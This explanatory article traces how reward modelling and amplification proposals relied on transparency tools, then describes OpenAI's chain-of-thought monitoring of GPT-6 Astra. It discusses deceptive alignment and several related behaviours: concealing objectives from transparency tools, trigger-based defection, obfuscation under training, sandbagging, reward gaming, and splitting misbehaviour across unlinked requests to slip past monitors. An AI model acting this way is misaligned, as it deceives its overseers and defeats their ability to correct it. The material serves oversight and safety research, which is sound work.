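# Chain-of-thought monitoring and the transparency role in reward modelling proposals

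## What are reward models, transparency tools and reasoning traces?

Reward modelling trains an AI system for tasks where nobody can write the goal down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the system. Between 2018 and 2020, several AI safety researchers proposed building advanced AI this way. They paired the method with transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a neural network to see what it computes. Chain-of-thought monitoring came later. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor reads this reasoning trace for signs of misbehaviour. Both transparency tools and monitors are meant to reveal things about a model that its final answers don't.

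### The reward modelling loop

Suppose a company wants an assistant that writes reports, such as a summary of last quarter's sales for a manager. No programmer can specify in code what makes a report good, but the manager can usually tell which of two drafts is better. Reward modelling relies on that ability.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described reward modelling as a loop. The user gives feedback on the system's behaviour, and a reward model learns from that feedback to score behaviour. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the agent, also called the policy, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward model and the agent train at the same time, so the user can see and correct what the agent has most recently learned. The reward model learns what to achieve, while the agent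 learns how to achieve it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. When a result, such as a report, is too long or too technical for the user to judge, they suggested that agents from earlier rounds of training help with the judging, a method called recursive reward modelling.

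For language models the feedback usually consists of comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the standard version. The assistant writes two reports, A and B, in answer to the same request, and a person picks one. The reward model r gives each report a number, and training looks for the numbers that best fit people's choices under the rule

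P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

If the two scores are equal, the rule predicts that people will choose each report half the time. If A leads by 3, it predicts that they will choose A about 95 per cent of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every report's score would not change the predictions. The agent then trains to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty, an agent under strong pressure to score well may exploit the reward model's flaws instead of writing better reports.

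This loop is now one part of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of language models into imitating good examples, learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

### Two questions about the trained assistant

The reward may not describe what we want. If managers tend to pick the longer and more confident draft, the reward model will learn to score length and confidence, and the assistant will pad its reports. Leike and colleagues call this reward gaming, and they reproduce an example from Atari video games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed. A commercial example is the April 2025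 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model extremely flattering. Lambert recounts that the model validated a user who reported feeling like a god and a prophet, and he notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if they overvalue support relative to accuracy.

Even if the reward model is faultless, the trained agent may not pursue that reward. Suppose the reward model gives high scores only to accurate reports, and the client's spreadsheet contained the right figures in every training task. An assistant that aims at accuracy and one that aims to agree with the spreadsheet would then write the same reports and earn the same scores. Their reports would differ only when a spreadsheet contained an error.

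A model's learned objective is the goal it actually pursues after training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) illustrate how this objective can differ from the reward, using a maze in which every door is red during training. An agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody could tell which until the doors turned blue. They use "outer alignment" for the match between the reward and human intentions, and "inner alignment" for the match between the learned objective and the reward.

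Leike and colleagues described a gap between the reward model and the objective an agent seems to follow. Most of the causes they listed were ordinary engineering problems, such as rewards that come too rarely or an agent that explores too little. Hubinger and colleagues later raised a more specific concern, that a network might internally search through possible actions for those that do well by an objective of its own. They did not claim that every network does this, and behaviour alone cannot show whether a given one does, because that depends on its internal structure. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without pursuing any objective. If they are right, someone who wants to know a model's objective has a reason to look inside it.

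Deceptive alignment makes that reason stronger. Suppose the assistant's learned objective is for reports to favour one supplier, and it can predict that slanted reports will score badly and that bad scores will lead to changes in the network that remove the preference. It would then get the most slanted reports in the long run by writing fair ones until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy case with five rounds, the first two of which are training. An agent that follows its own objective from the start succeeds once before training changes it. If it instead does what the trainers want for two rounds, it succeeds in the remaining three.

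They argue that deceptive alignment requires a model to have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, some grasp of what training is selecting for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually pass. In 2019 they called it hypothetical, and they treated whether these conditions are possible separately from whether they are likely. Throughout training, a manager overseeing a deceptively aligned assistant would get the same good reports as from an assistant that really aims at good reports.

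### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Each run of the model is called a forward pass. The system then picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. Writing a one-page report takes several hundred passes.

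Within a pass, the input goes up through a fixed stack of layers, each of which computes its results from those of the layer below. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a layer can also use results from earlier positions in the text, but only from lower layers. So a conclusion that the network reaches in its top layers can get back to the bottom ones only as a written token, which the next pass takes as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories and institutes, bases its case for monitoring on this constraint, because it means that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to go through the text at some point.

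In the sales report example, the assistant may have to total each region's sales, convert the totals into one currency, compare growth rates and then decide which region to lead with. Each step needs the result of the one before. If the chain is too long for the layers to complete in one pass, the assistant has to write down an intermediate result, such as the northern region's total, so that later passes can use it.

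A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, after people found that models broke problems into steps when asked to think step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length before they answer. The trace serves as working memory because later computation draws on it. The model generates the trace by the same process as its final answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the trace is complete or accurate.

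Training can reward only the final answer and not the reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues point out that the trace then changes only to the extent that it helps produce a good answer, and they compare it in this respect to the network's internal activity. The trace may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

A network's design determines how much computation it can do between one readable token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats tokens as "interpretable bottlenecks" between stretches of computation that are hard to read. Designs also vary more than they used to. DiffusionGemma, for example, is a text-diffusion model, which does not write strictly one token after another. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures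 for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, media outlets have reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning without writing it out, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

### Reading the network and reading the text

An overseer who wants more information than the finished report contains can look in two places, the first of which is the network itself. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one report to the next. Its activations are the numbers that each forward pass computes to produce a token. A transparency tool is any method that reads weights or activations to learn what a model computes or pursues. Such a tool can in principle detect computation that never appears as text, though this requires interpreting a very large number of unlabeled values.

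Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how hard it can be to interpret even a simple tool. They gave a reasoning model 200 tasks in finding security flaws in code. Then they trained probes (small classifiers) to tell from the model's activations whether its trace contained particular steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but classifiers given only the text did about equally well. The researchers had recorded the activations while the model reread its own trace, so the probes may just have picked up what it was reading.

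To test whether the pattern that one probe had found affected the model's verdict, Li and colleagues erased it from the activations. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they erased random patterns. This suggests the pattern played some part in the verdict, although the sample is small and the difference is modest.

A chain-of-thought monitor is a second model, or a person, that reads reasoning traces and flags signs of misbehaviour. Someone can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. Anyone who knows the language can start monitoring traces, but can check only what the model has written. Some providers release a summary instead of the raw trace, and Li and colleagues warn that a summary can leave out hesitations and self-corrections, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

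Faithfulness and monitorability describe how good a trace is for this purpose. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the assistant slanted a report, from what the monitor is shown. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the trace, because a weak monitor may miss what a better one would catch.

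Researchers measure faithfulness and monitorability in different ways. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness through behaviour, since nobody can observe directly whether a trace matches the model's computation. A predictor sees the model's answer and trace for one question and has to guess its answer to a slightly altered question. The score is how much the trace improves the guess. To test monitorability, the experimenters introduce something that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that reads only the trace has to detect the influence.

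A trace can reflect the computation but be too technical for the monitor to judge, or it can leave out half the reasoning and still mention the one fact that reveals the misbehaviour. In the security study, Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury's grades exactly matched those of human reviewers for 42 per cent of the analyses, whereas marking every analysis "correct" would have matched for 53 per cent.

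In a second study, the researchers added hints that appealed to an authority, and a monitor correctly separated the answers that the hints had changed from those they had not. Seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. This case is weaker evidence, because a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, and failing to find a mechanism does not show that the traces were unfaithful. Still, successful monitoring does not prove that a trace is faithful.

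Davies and Bearman nonetheless count faithfulness among five conditions for useful monitoring. The others are that the trace exists and is necessary for complex reasoning, that people can read it, that the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and that reading the trace adds something beyond watching actions alone. Korbak and colleagues require less, because they think a trace can be a valuable extra layer of safety without representing all of the reasoning.

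How faithful a reasoning trace must be depends on what it is used for. If an assistant writes down its plan to slant a report, a monitor needs only that sentence to catch it. In the proposals of 2018 to 2020, transparency tools had broader uses, including detecting deception and checking what a model had learned to pursue. Can reading the trace serve those purposes in place of inspecting the network?

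## What did reward modelling and amplification proposals want transparency tools to do?

The 2018 reward modelling agenda relied on transparency tools far less than later versions did. Leike and colleagues brought them in near the end of their paper, when they asked how anyone could be confident that a trained agent does what its user intends. Two years later, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a version of the same method in which transparency tools are part of training and the safety of the result depends on them.

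### Interpretability in the 2018 agenda

Leike and colleagues listed five ways to earn trust in an agent: design choices, testing, interpretability (the field that develops transparency tools), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. They hoped this work would eventually produce safety certificates, meaning evidence that could convince an outside party. A certificate might be a score on a secret set of tests, a machine-checked proof, or something learned by looking inside the network. They had no strong tools to offer and described deep networks as mostly black boxes. They cited early work, such as maps of an agent's internal states and studies of what an agent attends to when it decides.

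Reward modelling keeps the reward model separate from the agent, so a developer can examine what the system rewards without understanding how the agent earns those rewards. Leike and colleagues expected the reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than the agent, provided that judging a result is easier than producing it. In the sales report example, the reward model only has to recognise a good report, while the agent has to write one.

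A developer can sometimes check a reward model without inspecting its internals. Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the learned reward with the game's own score in nine Atari games. The two agreed well in games such as Beamrider and Q*bert and poorly in others, including Breakout and Private Eye. But this check needs a true score, and sales reports have none. A tool that showed whether the reward model responds to accuracy or to confident phrasing would let the developer check it without such a score.

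Leike and colleagues argued that a developer who understands the reward model well enough to trust it also knows the agent's aim. That holds only if the agent pursues the reward, but the assistant that learned to agree with the client's spreadsheet does not pursue it.

Leike and colleagues also allowed for inspecting the agent, but made this optional. In recursive reward modelling, an earlier agent might help the user by interpreting the next agent's internals, summarising data or solving a smaller problem. Users could give feedback on the "cognitive process" behind an outcome, but Leike and colleagues thought this might be hard if the agent is not very interpretable. In the basic version of the method, the user judges only outcomes.

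### A plan for a person to approve

The part of the agenda that most resembles today's reading of reasoning traces is Leike and colleagues' suggestion to split the agent into a plan generator and a plan executor. The generator writes a plan that people can read, which could be as broad as a business plan or as detailed as a cooking recipe. The user can review and approve the plan before the executor carries it out.

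For the sales report, the generator might propose to total each region's sales, convert the totals into one currency and open with the region that grew fastest. Like someone monitoring a trace, the manager reads ordinary text, needs no tool for interpreting activations, and can stop an action before it happens, in this case by objecting before the executor starts writing. The plan has an advantage over a trace because the executor takes it as its instructions, which links the text to the action by design. A reasoning model has no separate generator and executor, and its final answer may not follow from what it wrote.

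Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the executor, which is a trained network, will follow it. The plan also doesn't show why the generator chose it. A generator that favours one supplier could propose starting with the region where that supplier does best, and cite the region's growth as the reason.

Leike and colleagues noticed a related problem with building natural language into the reward model. They thought language might make the model much easier to interpret, especially for abstract concepts that are hard to show in a picture. But they did not expect a network's internal representations to correspond neatly to short phrases by default. Developers would probably have to train for this correspondence "without producing rationalizations". A rationalisation here would be a sensible phrase that doesn't match what the network computed, so their concern is an early form of the worry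 about whether a trace is faithful.

### Inspecting the reward model and the agent

Hubinger (2020) noted in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that most work on reward modelling, amplification and similar methods had focused on outer alignment (the choice of reward) and offered much less on inner alignment (what the trained model pursues). He therefore gave each of his eleven proposals an inner alignment component, which was always either a transparency tool or a form of oversight that depends on one. He also asked whether a leading developer could adopt each method without losing its lead, and whether the resulting system would be useful enough for people to want it.

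Hubinger cautioned that these were his own versions of the proposals, which the people who originated the ideas might not endorse. This applies especially to recursive reward modelling. He acknowledges in a footnote that Leike and colleagues mention oversight of the agent's thinking as a possibility but leave it out of their base proposal. The strong demand for transparency tools therefore comes from Hubinger's reconstruction, not from the DeepMind agenda itself.

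His simplest version of reward modelling is "narrow", meaning limited to one task or domain. The user trains a reward model and an agent together, as in the 2018 agenda, and the agent also learns to halt when it meets a situation too unlike its training. The user inspects the inside of both networks with transparency tools and gives feedback on what they are doing. This feedback goes into training, so the user can correct problems as they develop. No other model helps the user, so the method works only if a person with good tools can keep deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour from developing in either network.

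Hubinger suggested that that person could verify that the reward model isn't running an internal search for an objective of its own, and that the agent is myopic. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how close it comes to a reference answer, rather than for the output's consequences.

Myopia would rule out deceptive alignment. The deceptive agent in the five-round example gives up two rounds to gain the other three. A myopic agent, which ignores later rounds, would never make that trade. If tools can recognise myopia more easily than they can recognise deception, verifying myopia is an easier way to rule out deception than looking for it directly. Hubinger hoped that myopia would be easier to recognise, but he did not have a tool that could verify it.

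Leike and colleagues had agreed that myopic agents, which maximise only their immediate reward, might be less prone to some safety problems. But the user of such an agent has to work out which steps lead to a good result in the end, and becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm. Hubinger saw the same limitation in his narrow version, which might work only for tasks where each step can be rewarded separately. The alternative is to verify that the agent treats each whole task separately, so that it plans within one sales report but not across several. He thought this could be much harder to verify, because such behaviour may be much less natural for a model.

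### A check before release

Developers can also use transparency tools just once, inspecting the trained model before release and starting again if they find something wrong. Hubinger credits Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, with comparing this to a mulligan, a golf shot retaken without penalty.

He thought such a check could plausibly catch a model that had learned a stand-in for the intended goal, such as an assistant that aims to agree with the spreadsheet, but was unlikely to catch a deceptively aligned one. A model with a stand-in goal has no reason to hide what it is doing, so the tools only have to make a complicated network understandable. By the time anyone inspects a deceptively aligned model, it has already learned both its objective and a reason to conceal that objective, and it may be able to trick the tools. A method that works well on ordinary models could therefore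 fail on deceptive ones, where detection matters most.

Hubinger concluded that catching deceptive alignment would probably require building the checks into training, so that deception never develops. This is much harder than checking a finished network, where a tool has to work only once and can take as much time and expert attention as needed. During training, the tool has to work repeatedly on a network that keeps changing, and training will tend to select whatever passes the check.

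### What amplification writes down

An unaided person cannot judge every task, let alone inspect every network. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed amplification to give that person more help. A person answers a question while consulting copies of a model, and developers then train the model to give the same answer. The improved model can then help the person answer harder questions.

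Leike and colleagues illustrate one form of this by asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert could break the question into three smaller ones: how many people live in Denmark, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. Suppose copies of the model answer six million people, two pineapples, and two weeks. Danes would then eat 12 million pineapples a year, so a two-week supply, about 460,000, would be in the country at a time.

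The questions and answers form a tree of text, so anyone can trace the steps to the final figure and challenge any that look wrong. Leike and colleagues wrote that imitating expert reasoning in this way aims for better interpretability and greater trust than recursive reward modelling, although it might not be economically competitive. With such a complete written record, looking inside the network may seem unnecessary.

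But the tree records only what passes between calls to the model. If the model had answered that the average Dane eats four pineapples a year, the total would double to about 920,000 and the arithmetic would still be correct. Someone reading the tree could not tell whether the model had made an honest mistake or had raised the figure because it favours an importer. The expert could split that question further by asking separately about supermarkets and restaurants. But the model eventually has to answer a question without breaking it down, and the tree does not record the process inside the network that produces that answer.

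Most of the tree also disappears in training. Running many calls for every question is slow and expensive, so developers train a new model to predict the final answer directly, which is called distillation. Leike and colleagues compare this to training a game-playing network to estimate the result of a search without running it. After distillation, the model reads the question about pineapples and returns 460,000 without writing down the population, the consumption or the storage time.

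The next round starts from this new model. If every question splits into three, one call to the model after the first round stands in for three calls to the original. After five rounds, one call stands in for 3^5, or 243. A reader of the written tree at that stage sees three sub-questions and their answers, and each answer stands in for 243 earlier ones that nobody can read.

Distillation also does not guarantee that the network goes through those earlier steps internally. Training has matched its answers to the tree's, but many different computations could produce the same answers. The network might have learned a shortcut that usually works, or be pursuing an objective that happens to favour the same answers during training.

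Hubinger makes a similar distinction. If training were perfect and endless, imitative amplification would produce the answers of an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Such a tree is arguably safe, and so a good thing to imitate, because people do all the thinking in it. But that doesn't establish that a real model, trained on limited data, has learned only to imitate it.

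### Building an overseer from the model

Hubinger proposed using the same combination of person and model for inspection. In what he calls intermittent oversight, developers periodically replace the copy of the model that the person consults. Each time, the person inspects the newly trained model with help from the previous version, using transparency tools and trying inputs that might provoke bad behaviour. The person could then delegate parts of the work of understanding a large network to a capable assistant.

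The overseer would have to inspect the model frequently, because a model that has only just become deceptive may be easy to catch, but one that has had time to disguise its reasoning is much harder to catch. For this reason too, Hubinger suggested that the overseer check for myopia rather than for deception itself. Under amplification, a myopic model would choose the answer closest to what the tree of people would give, regardless of the consequences.

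Hubinger also considered whether the overseer could keep up with the model. The overseer is always at least as strong as the model that training imitates, but the newly trained model may be stronger than the one it imitates because it can do the same work more compactly. He notes that it must work more compactly, since the method would otherwise be too expensive to compete. The compression that hides the question tree can therefore also make the model stronger than its overseer. Even a stronger overseer might miss a concealed thought if concealing thoughts is easier than finding them, and he thought this would depend largely on the quality of the transparency tools.

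A model that helps to inspect its own successor may already be untrustworthy, in which case its help is untrustworthy too. Hubinger had called this the recursion problem in an earlier post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. As one solution, he suggests having an older version, which developers already have grounds to trust, do the inspecting. If it finds a problem, the developers can search back through saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it. This works as long as a model cannot learn to deceive its overseer between one inspection and the next.

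### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

An overseer can be more capable than an agent and still reward it for the wrong thing. Christiano called the task of preventing this "informed oversight". A short 2016 wiki entry by jessicat, *Informed oversight*, describes an agent that produces an output y and an overseer that rewards it with B(y). The overseer cares about U(y), how good the output actually is. If B(y) estimates U(y) as well as the agent could, an agent that seeks a high reward will also do what the overseer wants. Otherwise the agent may earn a high reward for an output it could tell was bad.

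If an assistant has read 300 invoices and the manager has read none, the assistant can tell that a report misrepresents a supplier's prices and the manager can't, even if the manager knows far more about the business.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses Christiano's suggestion that an agent produce an explanation with every action. The agent's reward would be the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation was. Saunders objects that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's rating, and in those cases the agent has the wrong incentives.

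Suppose the manager would give a slanted report 9 points if they missed the slant and 2 points if they noticed it. A fair but less exciting report would get 5 points, and a full explanation earns a 3-point bonus.

| What the assistant does | Rating | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted report, slant not explained | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fair report, fully explained | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Slanted report, slant explained | 2 | 3 | 5 |

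The assistant does best if it slants the report and doesn't say so. A larger bonus for informative explanations would help only if somebody could measure how informative an explanation is. That requires knowing what the explanation left out, which is the problem the manager started with.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger wanted transparency tools to reveal the facts about the world that a model uses to produce its output, including those the output never mentions. He also borrowed a demanding standard from Christiano's work, that the overseer should know more about the model than the model does. The overseer would need to know more only about matters relevant to the oversight, but most of those concern the model's internal structure.

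### Failures that testing cannot reach

Good average performance isn't enough if a single failure could be catastrophic, so Christiano looked for worst-case guarantees that a model would not behave unacceptably on any input. As Hubinger recounts in the same post, "acceptable" is a much lower bar than "good", since honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. Christiano hoped that a model that is always acceptable and usually performs well would satisfy us, and that requiring acceptability would not make a difficult task much harder.

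Tests can offer some assurance, and Hubinger worked out how much. Assume that a model has the same chance p of behaving acceptably at every step, and that before testing we consider every value of p equally likely. If it then behaves acceptably in all m training steps, the probability of at least one failure in the next n steps of real use is

P(at least one failure) = n / (m + n + 1).

After a million training steps without a failure, the risk of a failure is about 0.1 per cent over a thousand steps of use and about 50 per cent over a million. So even a perfect training record is reassuring only if the model takes far fewer steps in use than it did in training. The assumption of equally likely values is cautious, and Hubinger hoped that real models would do better.

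The calculation also assumes that training and use are indistinguishable. A deceptively aligned model would look for differences between them, and it might find one that no tester can reproduce. Hubinger takes an example from Christiano about RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well unless its input contained those factors. It could check two proposed factors by multiplying them, but testers can't find the factors they would need to run the test. If somebody published them one day, they could appear in the model's input, and the model would then behave differently.

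Adversarial training normally means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it not to fail on them. Christiano proposed to relax the search so that the adversary only has to describe such an input instead of producing it, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then has to judge what the model would do. Some limit on the descriptions is necessary, because no model could pass if the adversary were free to describe "inputs that would make it want to kill everyone". Hubinger preferred to weight each description by how likely it is to come up. For a model M and a description d, his estimate is roughly

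risk ≈ the largest value, over all d, of P(d comes up in use) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given d).

Suppose the overseer thinks that 2 per cent of client spreadsheets will contain an error in one supplier's favour, and that the assistant would knowingly repeat half of those errors. The risk from that description is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 per cent, and this is the overall estimate if no other description scores higher. In relaxed adversarial training, developers train the model to lower this estimate while it learns its main task.

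Nobody can run the model on inputs that nobody can construct, so at least for those inputs, the second probability has to come from understanding how the model works. Hubinger therefore calls transparency the core problem and lists what tools would need to show: what information the model has about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, what it would do in situations that nobody can create, and, if it searches through possible actions, what it is searching for.

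Hubinger thought the overseer could treat every model as risky until it was transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it was safe. Any model that nobody understands would then fail, including a safe one. The approach therefore requires a model that performs competitively, that training can find without too much trouble, and that the overseer can understand well enough to be confident in it. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition, and he saw little chance of the approach working if no transparency method could meet it.

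Christiano has offered a reason to think that transparency tools could find the machinery behind clever misbehaviour by examining a network on familiar inputs, without analysing it in every conceivable situation. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can only make a part of the network intelligent if that part does something during training. A model capable of misbehaving cleverly must therefore use the same machinery on training data too, under conditions that happen to make it behave well. Christiano warned that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

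### Recursive reward modelling with oversight in the loop

In Hubinger's version of recursive reward modelling, a person evaluates the new agent's work with help from an earlier agent. With the same help, the person also estimates the probability that the new agent will act deceptively or catastrophically. Both the agent and the reward model are trained to lower that estimate. Feedback on the agent's thinking, which was optional in the 2018 agenda, thus becomes a second training signal.

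This signal is attractive because it pushes the model away from deception from the start. Relaxed adversarial training might stop deception from developing, whereas overseers who inspect the model only intermittently have to find deception that may have developed since the last inspection. The training could also save developers trouble, because a model trained to pass the inspection is more likely to pass.

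That last advantage is also the main danger. A model can start passing the transparency checks because it has become safe, or because training has given it unsafe internals that the tools can't distinguish from safe ones. Hubinger calls the second outcome an obfuscated model. Christiano was similarly concerned that developers who repeatedly use transparency tools to find and remove failures may remove only the failures they can understand. He advised that anyone who is unsure of their methods and discovers one potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Training on reasoning traces also raises the question of whether a model has become safe or only appears so, but the evidence there is separate.

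Reward modelling may make some of this harder than imitation would. An agent that earns reward over a whole task has a reason to plan ahead, so checking that it is myopic at every step may be impossible. Hubinger suggested checking for myopia over each whole task instead or, if that fails, finding some other condition that excludes deception. He left open whether reward modelling produces more deceptive models than imitation does. But he thought it might produce better assistants for the overseer, since it could be more effective at teaching models to use transparency tools.

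Hubinger proposed using transparency tools in debate, a method in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Each debater could inspect the other's internals and win by presenting evidence of deceptive thinking. But as he discusses, the debaters would seem to need examples of deceptive models to learn what such evidence looks like, and developers are trying not to create such models.

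### Six tasks for transparency tools

None of these authors had tools that could do what their proposals required. Hubinger expected that it would take major advances, and in 2018 Leike and colleagues could point only to preliminary work. The proposals are still useful as a specification. They give transparency tools six tasks, which any substitute, including the reading of traces, would have to take over:

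1. Show what the reward model rewards. A developer should be able to see whether high scores go to accurate reports or merely to confident ones, without needing a true score for comparison.

2. Detect deception before deployment. The tool has to work on a finished model that may be trying to conceal its objective, and it has to do so before the model can cause harm.

3. Verify a property that rules deception out. Myopia is the main candidate, and the tool must confirm that the model really has the property, since a deceptive model could behave as though it did.

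4. Supply a training signal. Developers should be able to train against the tool's findings and end up with a safer model, not one that has merely learned to pass.

5. Keep the overseer level with a growing model. As the model becomes more capable, the overseer needs to go on finding out what it knows and how it reaches its answers, including knowledge that the answers leave out.

6. Cover inputs that nobody has tested. The tool should support a judgement about how the model would behave in situations that testers did not think of or cannot create.

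## What do AI laboratories use chain-of-thought monitoring for?

OpenAI mainly uses chain-of-thought monitoring to catch misbehaviour while a model is working. Its staff also read traces to interpret safety tests, to study how training changes a model, and to reconstruct events after something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that reading traces had let the company catch models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. By September 2026 OpenAI was monitoring both internal and customer use of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model.

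### From trace to verdict to human review

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, describes a monitor that looks for signs that an assistant is going beyond the user's instructions. The monitor reads the assistant's trace, its tool calls (requests for other software to do something) and the rest of the conversation. If a company asks the assistant to prepare a quarterly sales report from the company's files, for example, the monitor checks whether the assistant is copying sensitive data without permission or deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. Within OpenAI, monitors also look for deception, cheating, sabotage and attempts to get around security controls.

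The system has more than one layer, and OpenAI intends the first to catch a larger share of misbehaviour than the second. A layer tuned this way usually raises more false alarms too, which a second layer can help filter out. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory monitors a million tasks a day, ten of which involve real misbehaviour. If the first layer catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand, it will produce about 1,009 alerts, nine of them real. If the second layer then dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps eight of the nine real cases, staff will receive about 18 alerts. They can investigate that many properly, but the two layers together will have missed two of the ten real cases.

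The system also assigns each issue a priority. Issues with the highest priority, P0, trigger a page to OpenAI's security team, and the system flags the others less urgently. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects a problem. For the most severe alerts, it pages people at any hour, and they can end the experiment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

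In the version for customers, the system can automatically pause or end a conversation when the monitor detects a potentially serious problem. In some products the user then sees an explanation and a list of the assistant's actions, and decides whether to let it continue. The reviewer may therefore be the manager who wanted the sales report, who may know the business well but have no training in spotting a misbehaving model. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

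The customer monitor runs alongside the assistant, which doesn't wait for a verdict before acting. OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, and that the monitor may miss some misbehaviour. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional "auto-review" mode in which another model examines, before they run, any tool calls that need special permissions, and either blocks them or asks the user. This mode can prevent a bad action, but it covers only those calls.

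### Trace only, actions only, or both

OpenAI tests three kinds of monitor, which differ in what they can read. All three see the inputs to the model, such as the manager's request. Suppose the assistant's finished report leaves out a price rise by one supplier:

| Monitor | What it reads besides the inputs | What it might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | The reasoning trace | A decision to leave out the price rise, if the assistant wrote one down |
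| Actions only | Tool calls, their results and the final answer | That the assistant opened the price file and didn't use it |
| Full context | All of the above | The omission and any written reason for it |

The monitor that OpenAI runs on Astra in practice has full context, so even when people call it chain-of-thought monitoring, it may have caught a given problem from the actions alone. Finding out what the trace contributes requires comparing the three.

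OpenAI expects actions to be enough to detect misbehaviour in many of the worst cases. If the assistant deletes the company's accounts, the deletion is evidence of misbehaviour whatever the trace contains. Traces are more useful for misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake, such as the missing price rise. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it, and its actions may look the same either way. A plan to fail in the trace shows that the model is sandbagging, but the absence of a plan doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

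### Where the monitors run

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on its own employees' use of coding agents. It monitored most of that traffic and many of its largest reinforcement learning runs, but monitored other research less. In August it began requiring trace monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use inside the company. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't comply with its new safeguards until the work complied.

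With Astra's release on 3 September, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers who use the model with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. One of OpenAI's older programming interfaces has no such monitoring, because a model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. Some requests through a newer interface can't be linked to earlier ones. The monitor still checks each of these requests, but it can't combine them into one history or automatically pause the conversation. If the assistant spread a problem over several such requests, each might look harmless on its own.

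The focus on tools also reflects a judgement that assistants are more dangerous when they can act directly. An assistant with access to files can delete them, whereas one that only writes text depends on a person to act on what it writes. But a manager who pastes sales figures into a chat can still receive a slanted report, and a monitoring system limited to tool use wouldn't review that report.

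OpenAI has a separate system to stop people from misusing its models for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and part of it uses classifiers that read activations. When the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system holds back the output while another check decides whether to block it. These classifiers are transparency tools, but their purpose is much narrower than that of the tools in the 2018 to 2020 proposals. They recognise dangerous material, which a model could produce simply because a user asked for it.

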